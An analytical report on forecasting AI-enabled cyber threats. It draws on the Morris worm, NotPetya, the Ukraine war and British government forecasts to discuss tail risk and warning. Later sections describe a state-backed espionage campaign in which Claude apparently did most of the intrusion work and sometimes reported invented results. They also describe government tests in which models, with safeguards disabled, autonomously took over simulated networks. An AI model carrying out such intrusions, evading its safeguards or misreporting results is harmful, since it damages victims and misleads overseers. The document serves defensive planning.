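# Forecasting AI Cyber Capabilities to Prepare for Unlikely, High-Consequence Events

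## Strategic surprise and the purpose of forecasting

Forecasting AI cyber capabilities means estimating what kinds of hacking AI systems will be able to do, and by when, so that governments can prepare. Much of this work concerns ordinary crime and espionage. The harder part is forecasting events that look unlikely but would do severe damage, such as an AI program that keeps itself running outside anyone's control, or a cyber operation that sets off a crisis between nuclear powers. The internet went through a mild version of such an event early in its history, and nobody had prepared for it.

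On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm began spreading across the internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine on its own, and this one is named after its author, Robert T. Morris. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), it started at Cornell University around 5 p.m. and had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT by midnight. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they had no capacity left for anything else. Spafford traced most of the overload to the worm's design, in which one copy in seven never checked whether another copy was already running.

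The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, rests on weak evidence. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, it seems to have been extrapolated from an estimate that 10 per cent of MIT's machines were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers, or 2 to 5 per cent of the network.

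It is clearer that the defenders were unprepared. "There were no plans or procedures for such an emergency," the GAO auditors wrote, and users did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected their machines from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from the fixes being sent over it. At 3:34 in the morning, a Harvard researcher whom Morris had telephoned posted an anonymous warning with three short instructions for stopping the worm. The warning took more than a day to get through. University volunteers still cleared most sites within two days. In mid-November DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the first coordination centre for such incidents, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University (today CERT/CC). It had a staff of five and over a hundred specialists on call, but no authority to give orders.

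### Some terms of attack and defence

An intrusion usually has several stages. The attackers study the target and get into a first machine through a software flaw or a stolen password. They then gain wider rights on it, move to other machines, and finally carry out their goal, which may be copying data, locking it for ransom or stopping a service. A flaw with no fix yet is called a zero-day, and the fix is called a patch. Publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was, so attackers can exploit it on machines where the patch has not yet been installed. In October 1988, for example, Berkeley sent out a patch for a file-transfer program. In the following weeks, intruders used the same flaw to enter the research company Mitre, which had patched many of its computers but not the one they entered, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where another vendor had not yet supplied a fix.

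AI affects both sides of the race. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and an AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. Researchers test agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attack and defence, and measure how far the agents get through the stages of an intrusion. Planners worry most about agents that don't need a human at any stage. Some researchers use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, for an agent that could run a whole hacking campaign by itself over weeks or months.

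### Surprise and the arithmetic of the tail

Specialists had long known that UNIX, the operating system the worm attacked, had security weaknesses. Yet Spafford wrote that the scale of the break-ins "came as a great surprise to almost everyone". Evidently, people can know of a weakness without planning for its consequences, and this gap is central to the idea of strategic surprise. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* recounts that scholars coined the term during the Cold War for unexpected military attacks. Here it means, more broadly, any event that upsets the assumptions behind a government's plans, whether or not someone had warned of it. The worm upset one such assumption, that each site could look after its own security.

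Tail risk is the risk of unlikely outcomes that would cause far more damage than usual. The standard way to compare such a risk with an everyday one is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by its damage. A 1 per cent chance of losing £100 billion has an expected loss of 0.01 × £100 billion = £1 billion, the same as a certain loss of £1 billion. A treasury that cared only about average losses would pay the same amount to avoid either.

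Planners have good reason to look beyond average losses. A treasury can budget for a certain bill of £1 billion, but it can't budget in the same way for a 1 per cent chance of losing £100 billion, because it will lose either nothing or the full amount. Suppose that chance applies afresh each year and the treasury saves £1 billion annually. The fund needs a century to cover the loss, but the chance that the event happens within the first ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. Over the whole century it is about 63 per cent. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI risk, uses this century-long calculation to show why a small but constant yearly risk is not safe to accept indefinitely. Insurers deal with rare losses by pooling many independent ones, but this works less well for software because thousands of machines share the same flaw, which is how the worm hit universities, government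 laboratories and military sites on the same night.

People also learn to reduce losses that occur every year, but they get no practice with a once-a-century loss. If the damage is irreversible, they have to prepare before the first failure. The first failure in 1988 was relatively mild. The Harvard researcher put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million, and the experts whom the GAO auditors consulted thought that a slightly enhanced worm could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. Network operators learned from the worm and gained CERT/CC without suffering that greater damage. Nobody planning for the failure of a power grid, or of the systems through which a state commands its nuclear weapons, can count on a first failure that mild.

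### Signals, noise and disbelief

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of surprise, examines why the attack of December 1941 caught the United States unprepared even though American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes and mostly predict Japan's diplomatic moves. She argued that the important signals, such as decoded cables and ship movements, were buried in a mass of conflicting or mistaken reports. "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds," she wrote (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). The failure looks so stupid afterwards because hindsight removes the noise.

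The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they get, not because intelligence services fail to warn. Stalin had abundant notice of the German invasion of June 1941 but thought he could avert it by not taking defensive measures that might look provocative. Betts found missed chances of the same kind before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. In an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he was pessimistic about remedies, arguing that worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and reorganisations either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems while solving old ones.

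The two accounts are closer than they first appear, as a simple calculation shows. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats warning as updating a probability with each signal and deciding whether to raise the alarm or wait. Suppose an attack has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and a signal appears before 80 per cent of real attacks but also in 10 per cent of quiet periods. After the signal, the probability of attack is (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 7.5 per cent. A leader who dismisses the signal will be right more than nine times in ten. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises the probability to 39 per cent, but by then there may be little time left.

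So disbelief can be reasonable as a judgement of probability and still be a bad decision. If an alert costs £1 billion and would prevent a £100 billion loss, it is worth raising at any probability above 1 per cent, including 7.5 per cent. Betts's account has the more practical consequence, which is that better collection and analysis reduce the noise but help little unless someone has worked out that threshold beforehand and decided how to respond to a moderately worrying signal. Wohlstetter probably would not have objected. In a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), she held that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision.

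The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to her book, gave a longer list of what surprise includes, with procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". The last describes the internet of 1988 better than lost signals or stubborn leaders do, because users, network operators and vendors had never settled who was responsible for stopping a worm. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning can succeed or fail to different degrees. The anonymous Harvard message, which was correct but a day late, belongs somewhere in the middle of her scale.

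### Forecasts, scenarios, exercises and plans

People who prepare for surprises use several tools that are easy to run together. They differ in the question each answers:

- A **forecast** answers how likely something is by a given date.
- A **scenario** answers what a possible future would look like in detail, so that planners can test their arrangements against it. It is not a prediction.
- An **exercise** answers what people would actually do in that scenario, by having them play out their decisions. With an opponent in play it becomes a wargame.
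- A **plan** answers who will do what, with what money and authority, and when.

Before the Morris worm of 1988, a forecast might have put a 10 per cent chance on a self-spreading program stopping a thousand computers before 1990. A scenario would have followed such a program through one night, as email failed along with everything else. In an exercise, administrators might well have disconnected their machines from the network and discovered an hour later that they could no longer receive the fix. The resulting plan would have needed a telephone list and a second channel for messages. Two US agencies set up backup channels after the worm.

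*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, describes two camps that disagree about which of these tools deserves the most trust. Probabilistic thinkers list the possible outcomes, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and spend where the expected benefit is greatest. Possibilistic thinkers, a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke, set aside odds that nobody can estimate and ask what the impact would be. Their best evidence comes from exercises such as Dark Winter, a 2001 simulation of a smallpox attack for American officials. It exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and quarrels between state and federal government, and those findings held whether or not an attack was likely.

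Montgomery and Nelson found problems both with using probabilities and with making judgements without them. When people work with probabilities, they round small ones down to zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the aviation regulator did not act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. In the earlier example, this rounding turns an expected loss of £1 billion into nothing. The method also requires someone to have thought of the outcome. Without probabilities, people rely on mental shortcuts. They anchor on the first estimate they hear, and they judge an event likely if something similar comes easily to mind, so planners keep preparing for a repeat of the last crisis.

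Leaving out the probabilities does not remove these habits, because readers of a scenario supply their own. A frightening story makes them neglect likelihood. A detailed story seems more plausible than a sketchy one, although every added detail makes it less probable. If each of five steps is 70 per cent likely once the one before has happened, all five will happen only 17 per cent of the time. Exotic scenarios also draw attention away from ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite a count in which 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, an American research organisation, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960. They repeat the argument that this fixation encouraged hair-trigger alerts, which made accidental war more likely. Their most extreme example is the "one percent doctrine" that preceded the invasion of Iraq, under which officials were to treat a 1 per cent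 chance of a threat as a certainty. This is as bad an error as rounding the chance to zero, because it multiplies the expected loss by a hundred.

Their advice is to commission many scenarios, include commonplace ones, bring in technical experts, and change the present world only as much as the story requires. Most of this is sensible, though they did not test whether it improves planning. The last rule has proved too restrictive for AI. A planner who applied it strictly in 2020, admitting only capabilities that already existed, would have ruled out the agents that now find serious flaws in widely used software.

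There can also be too many scenarios for anyone to read. Convergence Analysis describes how planners build them by picking a few uncertain features of the world and combining their possible values. Two features with three values each give nine scenarios, which a person can think through one by one. One study of AI risk used 14 features, which gave more than 15 million combinations, and narrowed them to four with the help of a computer and a survey of experts. As the survey suggests, planners need some idea of which scenarios are more likely before they can choose which to work on, so they still need forecasting.

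### What a forecast is for

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It found that the methods were immature and the predicted dates varied widely, and concluded that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios and stop optimising around a single date. Defence ministries already work this way. They prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack on the scale of September 2001 without first agreeing on the odds, because such events are plausible and would have severe consequences, and preparing for them takes a long time.

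Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to how people frame forecasting questions. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance. Suppose the event would cost £10 billion, so that the expected loss is £2 billion, and a ministry is considering a £100 million defence programme. If the programme would cut the probability to 15 per cent, it would save £500 million in expected losses and be well worth funding. If it would cut the probability only to 19.5 per cent, it would save £50 million, which is less than it costs. Because the 20 per cent forecast is the same in both cases, Sarma and colleagues want conditional forecasts of how the odds or timing would change under different policies.

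They slightly overstate this, since the number alone does set a ceiling. On expected loss alone, no programme against that event could be worth more than £2 billion, or £20 million if the probability were 0.2 per cent. That is enough to reject some proposals and rank others, but it can't show which of the remaining ones would work.

How much weight to give severe but unlikely cases remains contested, and the RAND team present arguments on both sides. Preparing too late could mean dangerous capabilities are in use without safeguards, while preparing too early still leaves useful testing facilities and trained staff. But money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, hasty rules can cripple defensive tools, and anyone can justify any marginal expense by citing a possible catastrophe. The team favour measures that would be useful across many futures. They are more cautious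 about security, where they say policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond when a capability is demonstrated, without waiting for its widespread use.

A warning indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a scenario is becoming more likely, and a trigger is the level of that indicator at which an agreed action starts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, at which point planners who had assumed slow progress should revise their assumptions. They are wary of automatic responses because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically, partly because people argued about what each meant as it happened. Their triggers therefore start a reassessment and leave the response open. A reassessment may still fail if leaders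 disbelieve the warnings they receive, as the leaders Betts describes did.

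## Ukraine: the NotPetya attack of 2017 and the cyberwar expected in 2022

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the effects of Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine. In 2017 Russian hackers released NotPetya there, and it did far more damage around the world than its victims had prepared for. In 2022 many experts expected a cyber offensive that would help decide the war, but its effects were modest.

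### NotPetya

The NotPetya program began destroying data on 27 June 2017. In *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study, Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) traced how it reached its victims. Hackers, probably from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into a Ukrainian software firm whose tax program ran in about 80 per cent of the country's businesses. They hid a back door in the tax program's updates and sent NotPetya through it. NotPetya then spread on its own. It exploited a Windows flaw using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and it collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, including ones with the latest patches. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not have recovered their data by paying.

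NotPetya reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer in Odessa with the tax program installed. Maersk's offices shared one global network, and 17 of the company's 76 ports stopped working.

Analysts disagree about whether Russia intended this. Steinberg and colleagues think it wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, a February 2022 article in War on the Rocks by the political scientists Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, cites an analysis by the security company ESET, which found that the hackers had underestimated how far the program would spread. It hit 65 countries, including Russia, where it disrupted the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. The same group's next destructive program, BadRabbit, had controls to limit its spread. An accident explains these facts better than a plan does. If NotPetya's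 wide spread was an accident, the attackers also failed to forecast its effects.

The usual estimate of the total loss from NotPetya, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Steinberg and colleagues list losses of $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $250–300 million at Maersk and nearly $190 million at the food company Mondelēz. Together these make up less than a fifth of the total. The rest would have to come from hundreds of other firms and from indirect losses, such as those of truckers stuck at Maersk's ports, so the $10 billion is hard to check. Even the company figures are uncertain, and some Maersk employees suspected that theirs was too low. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk put the damage to Ukraine itself at half a percentage point of the year's GDP.

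Two security researchers, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, had described an event like this 13 years earlier. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) reports their estimate for a worm that attacked common Windows services and destroyed data. According to Dawn, they assumed state-sponsored attackers and an unpublished flaw. NotPetya matched their description except that its flaw was public, and Microsoft had already issued patches for most versions of Windows. But the estimate only described a plausible worst case, so companies could not use it to judge how likely such a worm was or how soon it might come.

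They had a much more direct warning in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to hit FedEx and Britain's National Health Service, at a cost of about $4 billion. Millions of machines still lacked the patch a month later. Maersk's staff had planned and budgeted a security redesign of its global network, but the company never carried it out because the improvements did not count towards its IT executives' pay.

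Maersk had a recovery plan, but it did not cover losing all its domain controllers at once. These roughly 150 servers recorded who could use which system, and each could restore the others if they failed. Losing all of them at once would be practically impossible if they failed independently, but NotPetya could disable them together. Maersk recovered only because one controller survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office, and employees flew its data to Britain. The company then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months.

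### The offensive that experts expected

*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022) collects several predictions that experts made as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border in late 2021. William Courtney and Peter Wilson of RAND warned of massive cyber attacks that would create "shock and awe causing Ukraine's defenses or will to fight to collapse". Jason Healey of Columbia University expected an invasion to open with cyber attacks. Keir Giles of the London think tank Chatham House thought a destructive cyber onslaught could extract concessions without an invasion, and a senior American official raised a similar possibility.

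Maschmeyer and Kostyuk disagreed before the invasion, predicting that hacking would play a secondary role. They had examined five major Russian operations against Ukraine since 2014 and found that only NotPetya had done damage on a scale that might matter strategically. Attacks on the power grid had cut electricity for six hours in 2015 and for 75 minutes in 2016. They argued that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so an operation is usually too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to serve a strategic goal. They saw no reason why the same hackers, with the same skills and targets, would do better in a war. They thought the main danger was that another attack would spread accidentally, as NotPetya had.

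Healey's prediction came true almost to the hour. According to *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Bateman (2022), GRU hackers disabled satellite modems on a network of the American company Viasat an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications" but later said the army had used Viasat only as a backup. Bateman still thinks it plausible that the attack, together with Russian jamming, hampered the troops defending Kyiv.

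Russia also released wipers, which are programs that delete data to disable systems. By late June, Microsoft had found eight kinds of destructive program aimed at 48 Ukrainian organisations. The security firm Talos had listed eight important wiper incidents worldwide between 2012 and 2018. But the attacks soon became less frequent. Microsoft counted 22 target organisations in the first week of the war, about three a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April. Most victims suffered only limited disruption.

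The predicted collapse did not happen. Missiles and shells did far more damage than hacking to almost every kind of target that Russia attacked by both means, and in November 2022 strikes on the power system left 4.5 million people without electricity. Exceptions listed by Lawfare include sabotage of the grid in September 2022 and a "catastrophic" outage at the telecoms company Kyivstar in 2023. Bateman, writing in December 2022, had found no evidence of a successful wartime cyberattack on the grid, which shows that early counts can miss attacks.

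### Why the effect was modest

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the main limit is on the attackers' side. Sophisticated operations need months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled labour, and the war goes on in the meantime. Kostyuk and Gartzke, whom the report cites, contrast hacking with artillery, which can keep firing as long as it has shells. Hackers who have used up one weakness must start looking for another.

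Suppose, for example, that an operation takes 4,000 hours of work and a unit has 100 hackers who each work 40 hours a week, so it can finish one operation a week. If the unit holds back its finished operations for 20 weeks, it can launch 20 on the first day of a war, but after that it can launch only one a week.

Bateman's evidence fits this pattern. He weighed 25 proposed causes and gave high importance to two that concern labour: Russia's cyber forces were too small for a war of this size, and they were slow to replace what they had used. He gave low importance to the idea that secrecy about the invasion had left the hackers unprepared, because then their attacks should have started badly and improved.

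He also rated several Ukrainian strengths highly. The country's internet had no single point whose loss would cripple it, foreign security companies helped to detect attacks, cloud providers moved government data abroad, and Starlink satellite terminals kept soldiers connected. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls Ukraine's defences the primary reason the cyberattacks had limited effect, and credits the country's experience of Russian attacks since 2014 and help from friendly countries and firms.

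Kostyuk and Gartzke are sceptical of that. The attacks they could observe looked hasty, and they think Moscow saw more value in using Ukrainian networks to eavesdrop and spread disinformation than in breaking them. Their earlier study of conflicts between rival states from 2000 to 2010 found that governments mostly run cyber and military operations independently, because the two serve different ends and are hard to coordinate. Russia may also have held back outside Ukraine. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Russian Cyberwar Against Ukraine Stumbles, Just Like Conventional One* (2023), thought Russia did not want to fight NATO as well, and called this a possible success for deterrence.

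Bateman concluded that the outcome had more than enough causes, so reversing one or two of them would probably not have changed it much. This is more convincing than any of the single explanations, but it does not show how much the preparation achieved.

### Telling a false alarm from a successful preparation

A warning can look wrong because it led people to prepare. If defenders strengthen their systems and the attack then does little harm, people looking back will see a predicted disaster that did not happen, just as they would if the danger had never existed.

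If a war passes with little cyber damage, that is strong evidence of a false alarm only when the defenders had not prepared. Suppose an analyst gives a 50 per cent chance that an enemy will attempt a massive cyber offensive. Suppose also that such an offensive does little damage 10 per cent of the time against unprepared defenders and 70 per cent of the time against prepared ones, and that there is never serious damage without an attempt. After a war with little damage, the probability that the enemy tried falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent, if the defenders were unprepared. It falls only to 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41 per cent, if they were prepared. When defenders have prepared, analysts therefore have to look at what happened between the warning and the outcome.

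| Question | Sign of a false alarm | Sign of successful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the enemy try? | Few serious attempts | Many attempts with little effect |
| What stopped the attacks? | The attackers' errors or lack of interest | Defences that existed beforehand |
| How did unprepared targets fare? | They escaped too | They suffered badly |
| What did the enemy do with access it already had? | Left it unused | Used it and failed |

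In Ukraine the enemy clearly tried. The number of wipers alone rules out a false alarm about Russia's willingness to attack.

There is also at least one good example of a successful defence. On 8 April 2022, GRU hackers tried to black out a Ukrainian region with an improved version of the program they had used on the grid in 2016. Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET caught the attack in progress. According to Zhora, it would have cut off 1.5 to 2 million people. Starlink and the emergency move of government data to foreign servers, two other popular explanations, helped later but cannot explain why the opening burst did so little. The first Starlink terminals arrived four days after the Viasat attack, and the data move began after the invasion.

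There is less evidence on unprepared targets. Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging attacks between 2015 and 2017. It suffered none as serious from 2018 until the invasion, although the fighting in the east continued. Bateman thinks investment in Ukraine's defences is a plausible reason. Yet even the grid attacks of 2015 and 2016, when those defences were weaker, caused outages of only a few hours. Without the later improvements, cyberattacks would probably have hurt Ukraine more in 2022, but these precedents don't suggest a collapse.

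Experts disagree on the last question in the table. Kostyuk and Gartzke argue that Russia, after years inside Ukrainian networks, probably had access to more targets than it damaged, which suggests that it chose not to damage the rest. Bateman doubts that Russia was sparing those networks for its own use, because it bombed data centres and broadcast towers. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that recorded incidents rose by 75 per cent while their average severity fell, but states that its data cannot separate the effects of Russian targeting decisions from those of Ukrainian resilience.

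On this evidence, the warning of an attack was right, and preparation probably prevented at least one large blackout. The predicted collapse probably wouldn't have happened even without that preparation. The forecasts of that winter account for only part of the preparation. The United States and Britain sent cyber teams to Ukraine in response to the threat, but much of the investment dated back to around 2017, after Russia had already attacked the grid.

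Forecasters could make this sorting easier by giving two estimates of the damage, one if defences stay as they are and one if a named improvement is made in time. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind. If the improvement were made and little damage followed, that would no longer count against the forecast.

### If AI supplies the labour

CNAS argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove the labour bottleneck by running operations from start to finish at machine speed. In the invented example, if AI cut the work per operation from 4,000 hours to 400, the same unit could finish ten operations a week and would not have to save them up. Commanders could order an attack during a battle instead of months before it. The outcome of 2022 would then be a poor guide to later wars, because the limit that caused it would no longer apply.

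The argument holds for labour, but labour was one constraint among many. Bateman thought that even doubling or tripling the number of Russian cyber operations might not have affected the war. A tenfold increase goes well beyond the case he considered, but it would not make hacking more useful to an army that can hit a power station with a missile. If Kostyuk and Gartzke are right that Moscow preferred spying to sabotage, attacks that took less labour would have changed even less.

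Not all of the months an attack takes are spent working, because hackers may have to wait for someone with the right access to log in or for a commander to choose a target. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the time an attack takes among nine advantages that defenders may have. He found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. Defenders can automate too, and Microsoft credits machine learning with stopping some attacks in Ukraine before any human had noticed them. CNAS warns that attackers could still gain more, since running the most powerful models over a whole network may cost defenders too much, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of it. It does not consider that outcome settled, and thinks decisions about how AI is developed and used can shift the balance.

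Given the trade-off that Maschmeyer and Kostyuk describe, AI might make operations faster and more intense without making them easier to control. Like NotPetya, such attacks would be poor weapons because they are hard to control, but they could still cause enormous losses in countries uninvolved in the war or spread to systems connected with nuclear forces. The tail risk could therefore grow even if CNAS is wrong about AI's military value.

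The best test of the CNAS argument would be a long war in which the attacker had AI agents able to do most of the work. In Ukraine, the number of organisations facing destructive attacks fell from 22 in the first week to about one a week within two months. If labour was the main limit on those attacks, the number should stay high in a war where AI agents supply most of it. A similar fall would be strong evidence against the argument if targets were still worth attacking and defences were no better than before.

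## British government forecasts of AI and the cyber threat, 2024 to 2026

Predictions like those made before the invasion of Ukraine are hard to score unless the forecaster gives a probability and a date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend the country's networks, gives both. Since January 2024 it has published three assessments of how AI will help hackers, using fixed probability terms. Outsiders can therefore check its forecasts, although whether the most important one proves correct depends on what the analysts meant by a few words.

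### The probability yardstick

The terms come from a scale that intelligence analysts across the British government share. They call it the PHIA probability yardstick, after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office develops their methods. Each term stands for an approximate range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
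| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

A reader who doesn't know the scale will probably misread some of the terms. In ordinary speech, "unlikely" often means that people can ignore something, but here it means about a 30% chance, which is too high to ignore when the harm would be serious.

The scale is too coarse at the low end, where the most important tail risks fall. "Remote chance" covers both 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent. For an event that would cost £100 billion, the expected loss is £5 billion at the higher probability and £10 million at the lower, and an analyst who uses only the official terms can't tell a minister which applies.

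### January 2024: existing techniques, improved

The NCSC published the first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024, covering the next two years. It thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving techniques that hackers already used. It expected sophisticated uses to require expertise, money and good training data, and said that "more advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025".

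They also estimated how much AI would help different attackers with each stage of an intrusion. Amateurs would gain most in phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. There was a realistic possibility that AI would help the most capable states get better malicious software. AI would give states and organised criminals minimal help in moving from one machine to others inside a network, and would give amateurs none.

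The judgement about 2025 appears to have been correct, since the first large hacking campaign known to have been carried out mostly by AI took place in September 2025. The estimate about moving through networks was less accurate, because AI did much of that work in the same campaign, four months before the estimate's two-year period ended.

The whole forecast rested on the assumption of "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", which the analysts said should be kept under review. The forecast would no longer apply if that assumption failed, so a loose definition of transformative AI could have excused almost any mistake. The NCSC's glossary defined it as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave as an example a system that surpasses people in most intellectual tasks. Rapid but ordinary improvements in commercial models would not meet that definition, so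 the forecast still applies. The analysts did not choose any warning indicators for a breakthrough, so planners who wanted to keep the assumption under review would have had to choose their own.

### May 2025: full automation "unlikely"

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. It expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps hackers find and exploit software flaws. It said the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It also expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large number that did not.

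One of the analysts' judgements was conditional, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. If defences lagged or stayed the same, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. They gave no probability for the case in which defences improved, so a minister could not use the judgement to estimate how much improving defences would reduce the risk.

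The most important judgement for highly autonomous agents is that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027. The next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", contains no probability term. Someone who remembered only that sentence would treat it as certain, although the analysts had given it roughly a 70 per cent chance.

The assessment's most informative forecast is also easy to overlook, because it appears in the body and not among the six key judgements at the top. Five of those six contain the words "almost certainly", and most were very unlikely to turn out false, such as the judgement that AI will continue to make parts of hacking more efficient.

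### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

Six months later the AI company Anthropic disclosed a case that at first looked like the event the NCSC had thought unlikely. In September 2025 it had detected a group using its Claude model as an agent for espionage, and it believed the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack and to decide what data to take.

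This was closer to what the NCSC had called "human-machine teaming", in which skilled hackers automate parts of an attack and direct the rest, than to full automation. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check them. That supports the claim that hackers would need to stay involved. The approvals are weaker evidence. An officer may approve each step because the AI is unreliable, or because a spy service wants to control what the AI does inside a foreign government's network, and better models would remove only the first reason.

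The campaign also shows that thresholds other than the one the NCSC chose matter. If Claude's share of the work was also its share of the hours, people had to supply only a tenth to a fifth of the labour, which would ease much of the bottleneck that CNAS describes. The number of attacks could then rise several times over while the forecast remained correct. But the last 10 per cent of the work matters a great deal for loss of control, because a person who has to approve each stage can also refuse.

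### The cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has models attack its cyber ranges without any human involvement. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each time, luck could explain much of the rise from three to six. The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three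 of ten attempts.

These results fell well short of what the NCSC had described. The model started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The designers had also arranged the flaws in a chain that led to the goal.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy. Both solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it, so the models had to find their own, which they did without human help.

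AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures what the models can do. Ordinary users of the public versions would not get the same help, but that is less reassuring about skilled attackers, because the NCSC's analysts had expected skilled criminals to concentrate on getting around safeguards.

### What would count as the event

Whether the unlikely event has now happened depends on how one reads the forecast. The three cases differ in the features that matter:

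| Case | People's part during the attack | Defences | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Approved key steps | Those of real organisations | Yes |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | None | Weak, and access already given | No |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | None | Stronger controls, no planted route | No |

A sensible definition of "fully automated" allows people to set the goal at the start but do nothing afterwards. A stricter definition that counted choosing the target as human involvement would exclude every attack that a government ordered. The espionage campaign does not meet even the looser definition, because people approved steps along the way.

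A bigger difficulty is that the NCSC wrote of the "development" of such attacks, which could mean that somebody becomes able to carry them out or that somebody actually does. If it means the ability, a fair judge could say Zero Energy comes close enough to count, though a strict one would object that a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one with a security team watching it. If it means an actual attack, none of the three cases qualifies. "To 2027" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the start or the end of that year. If it means the start, the forecast expires less than a month after the Zero Energy result.

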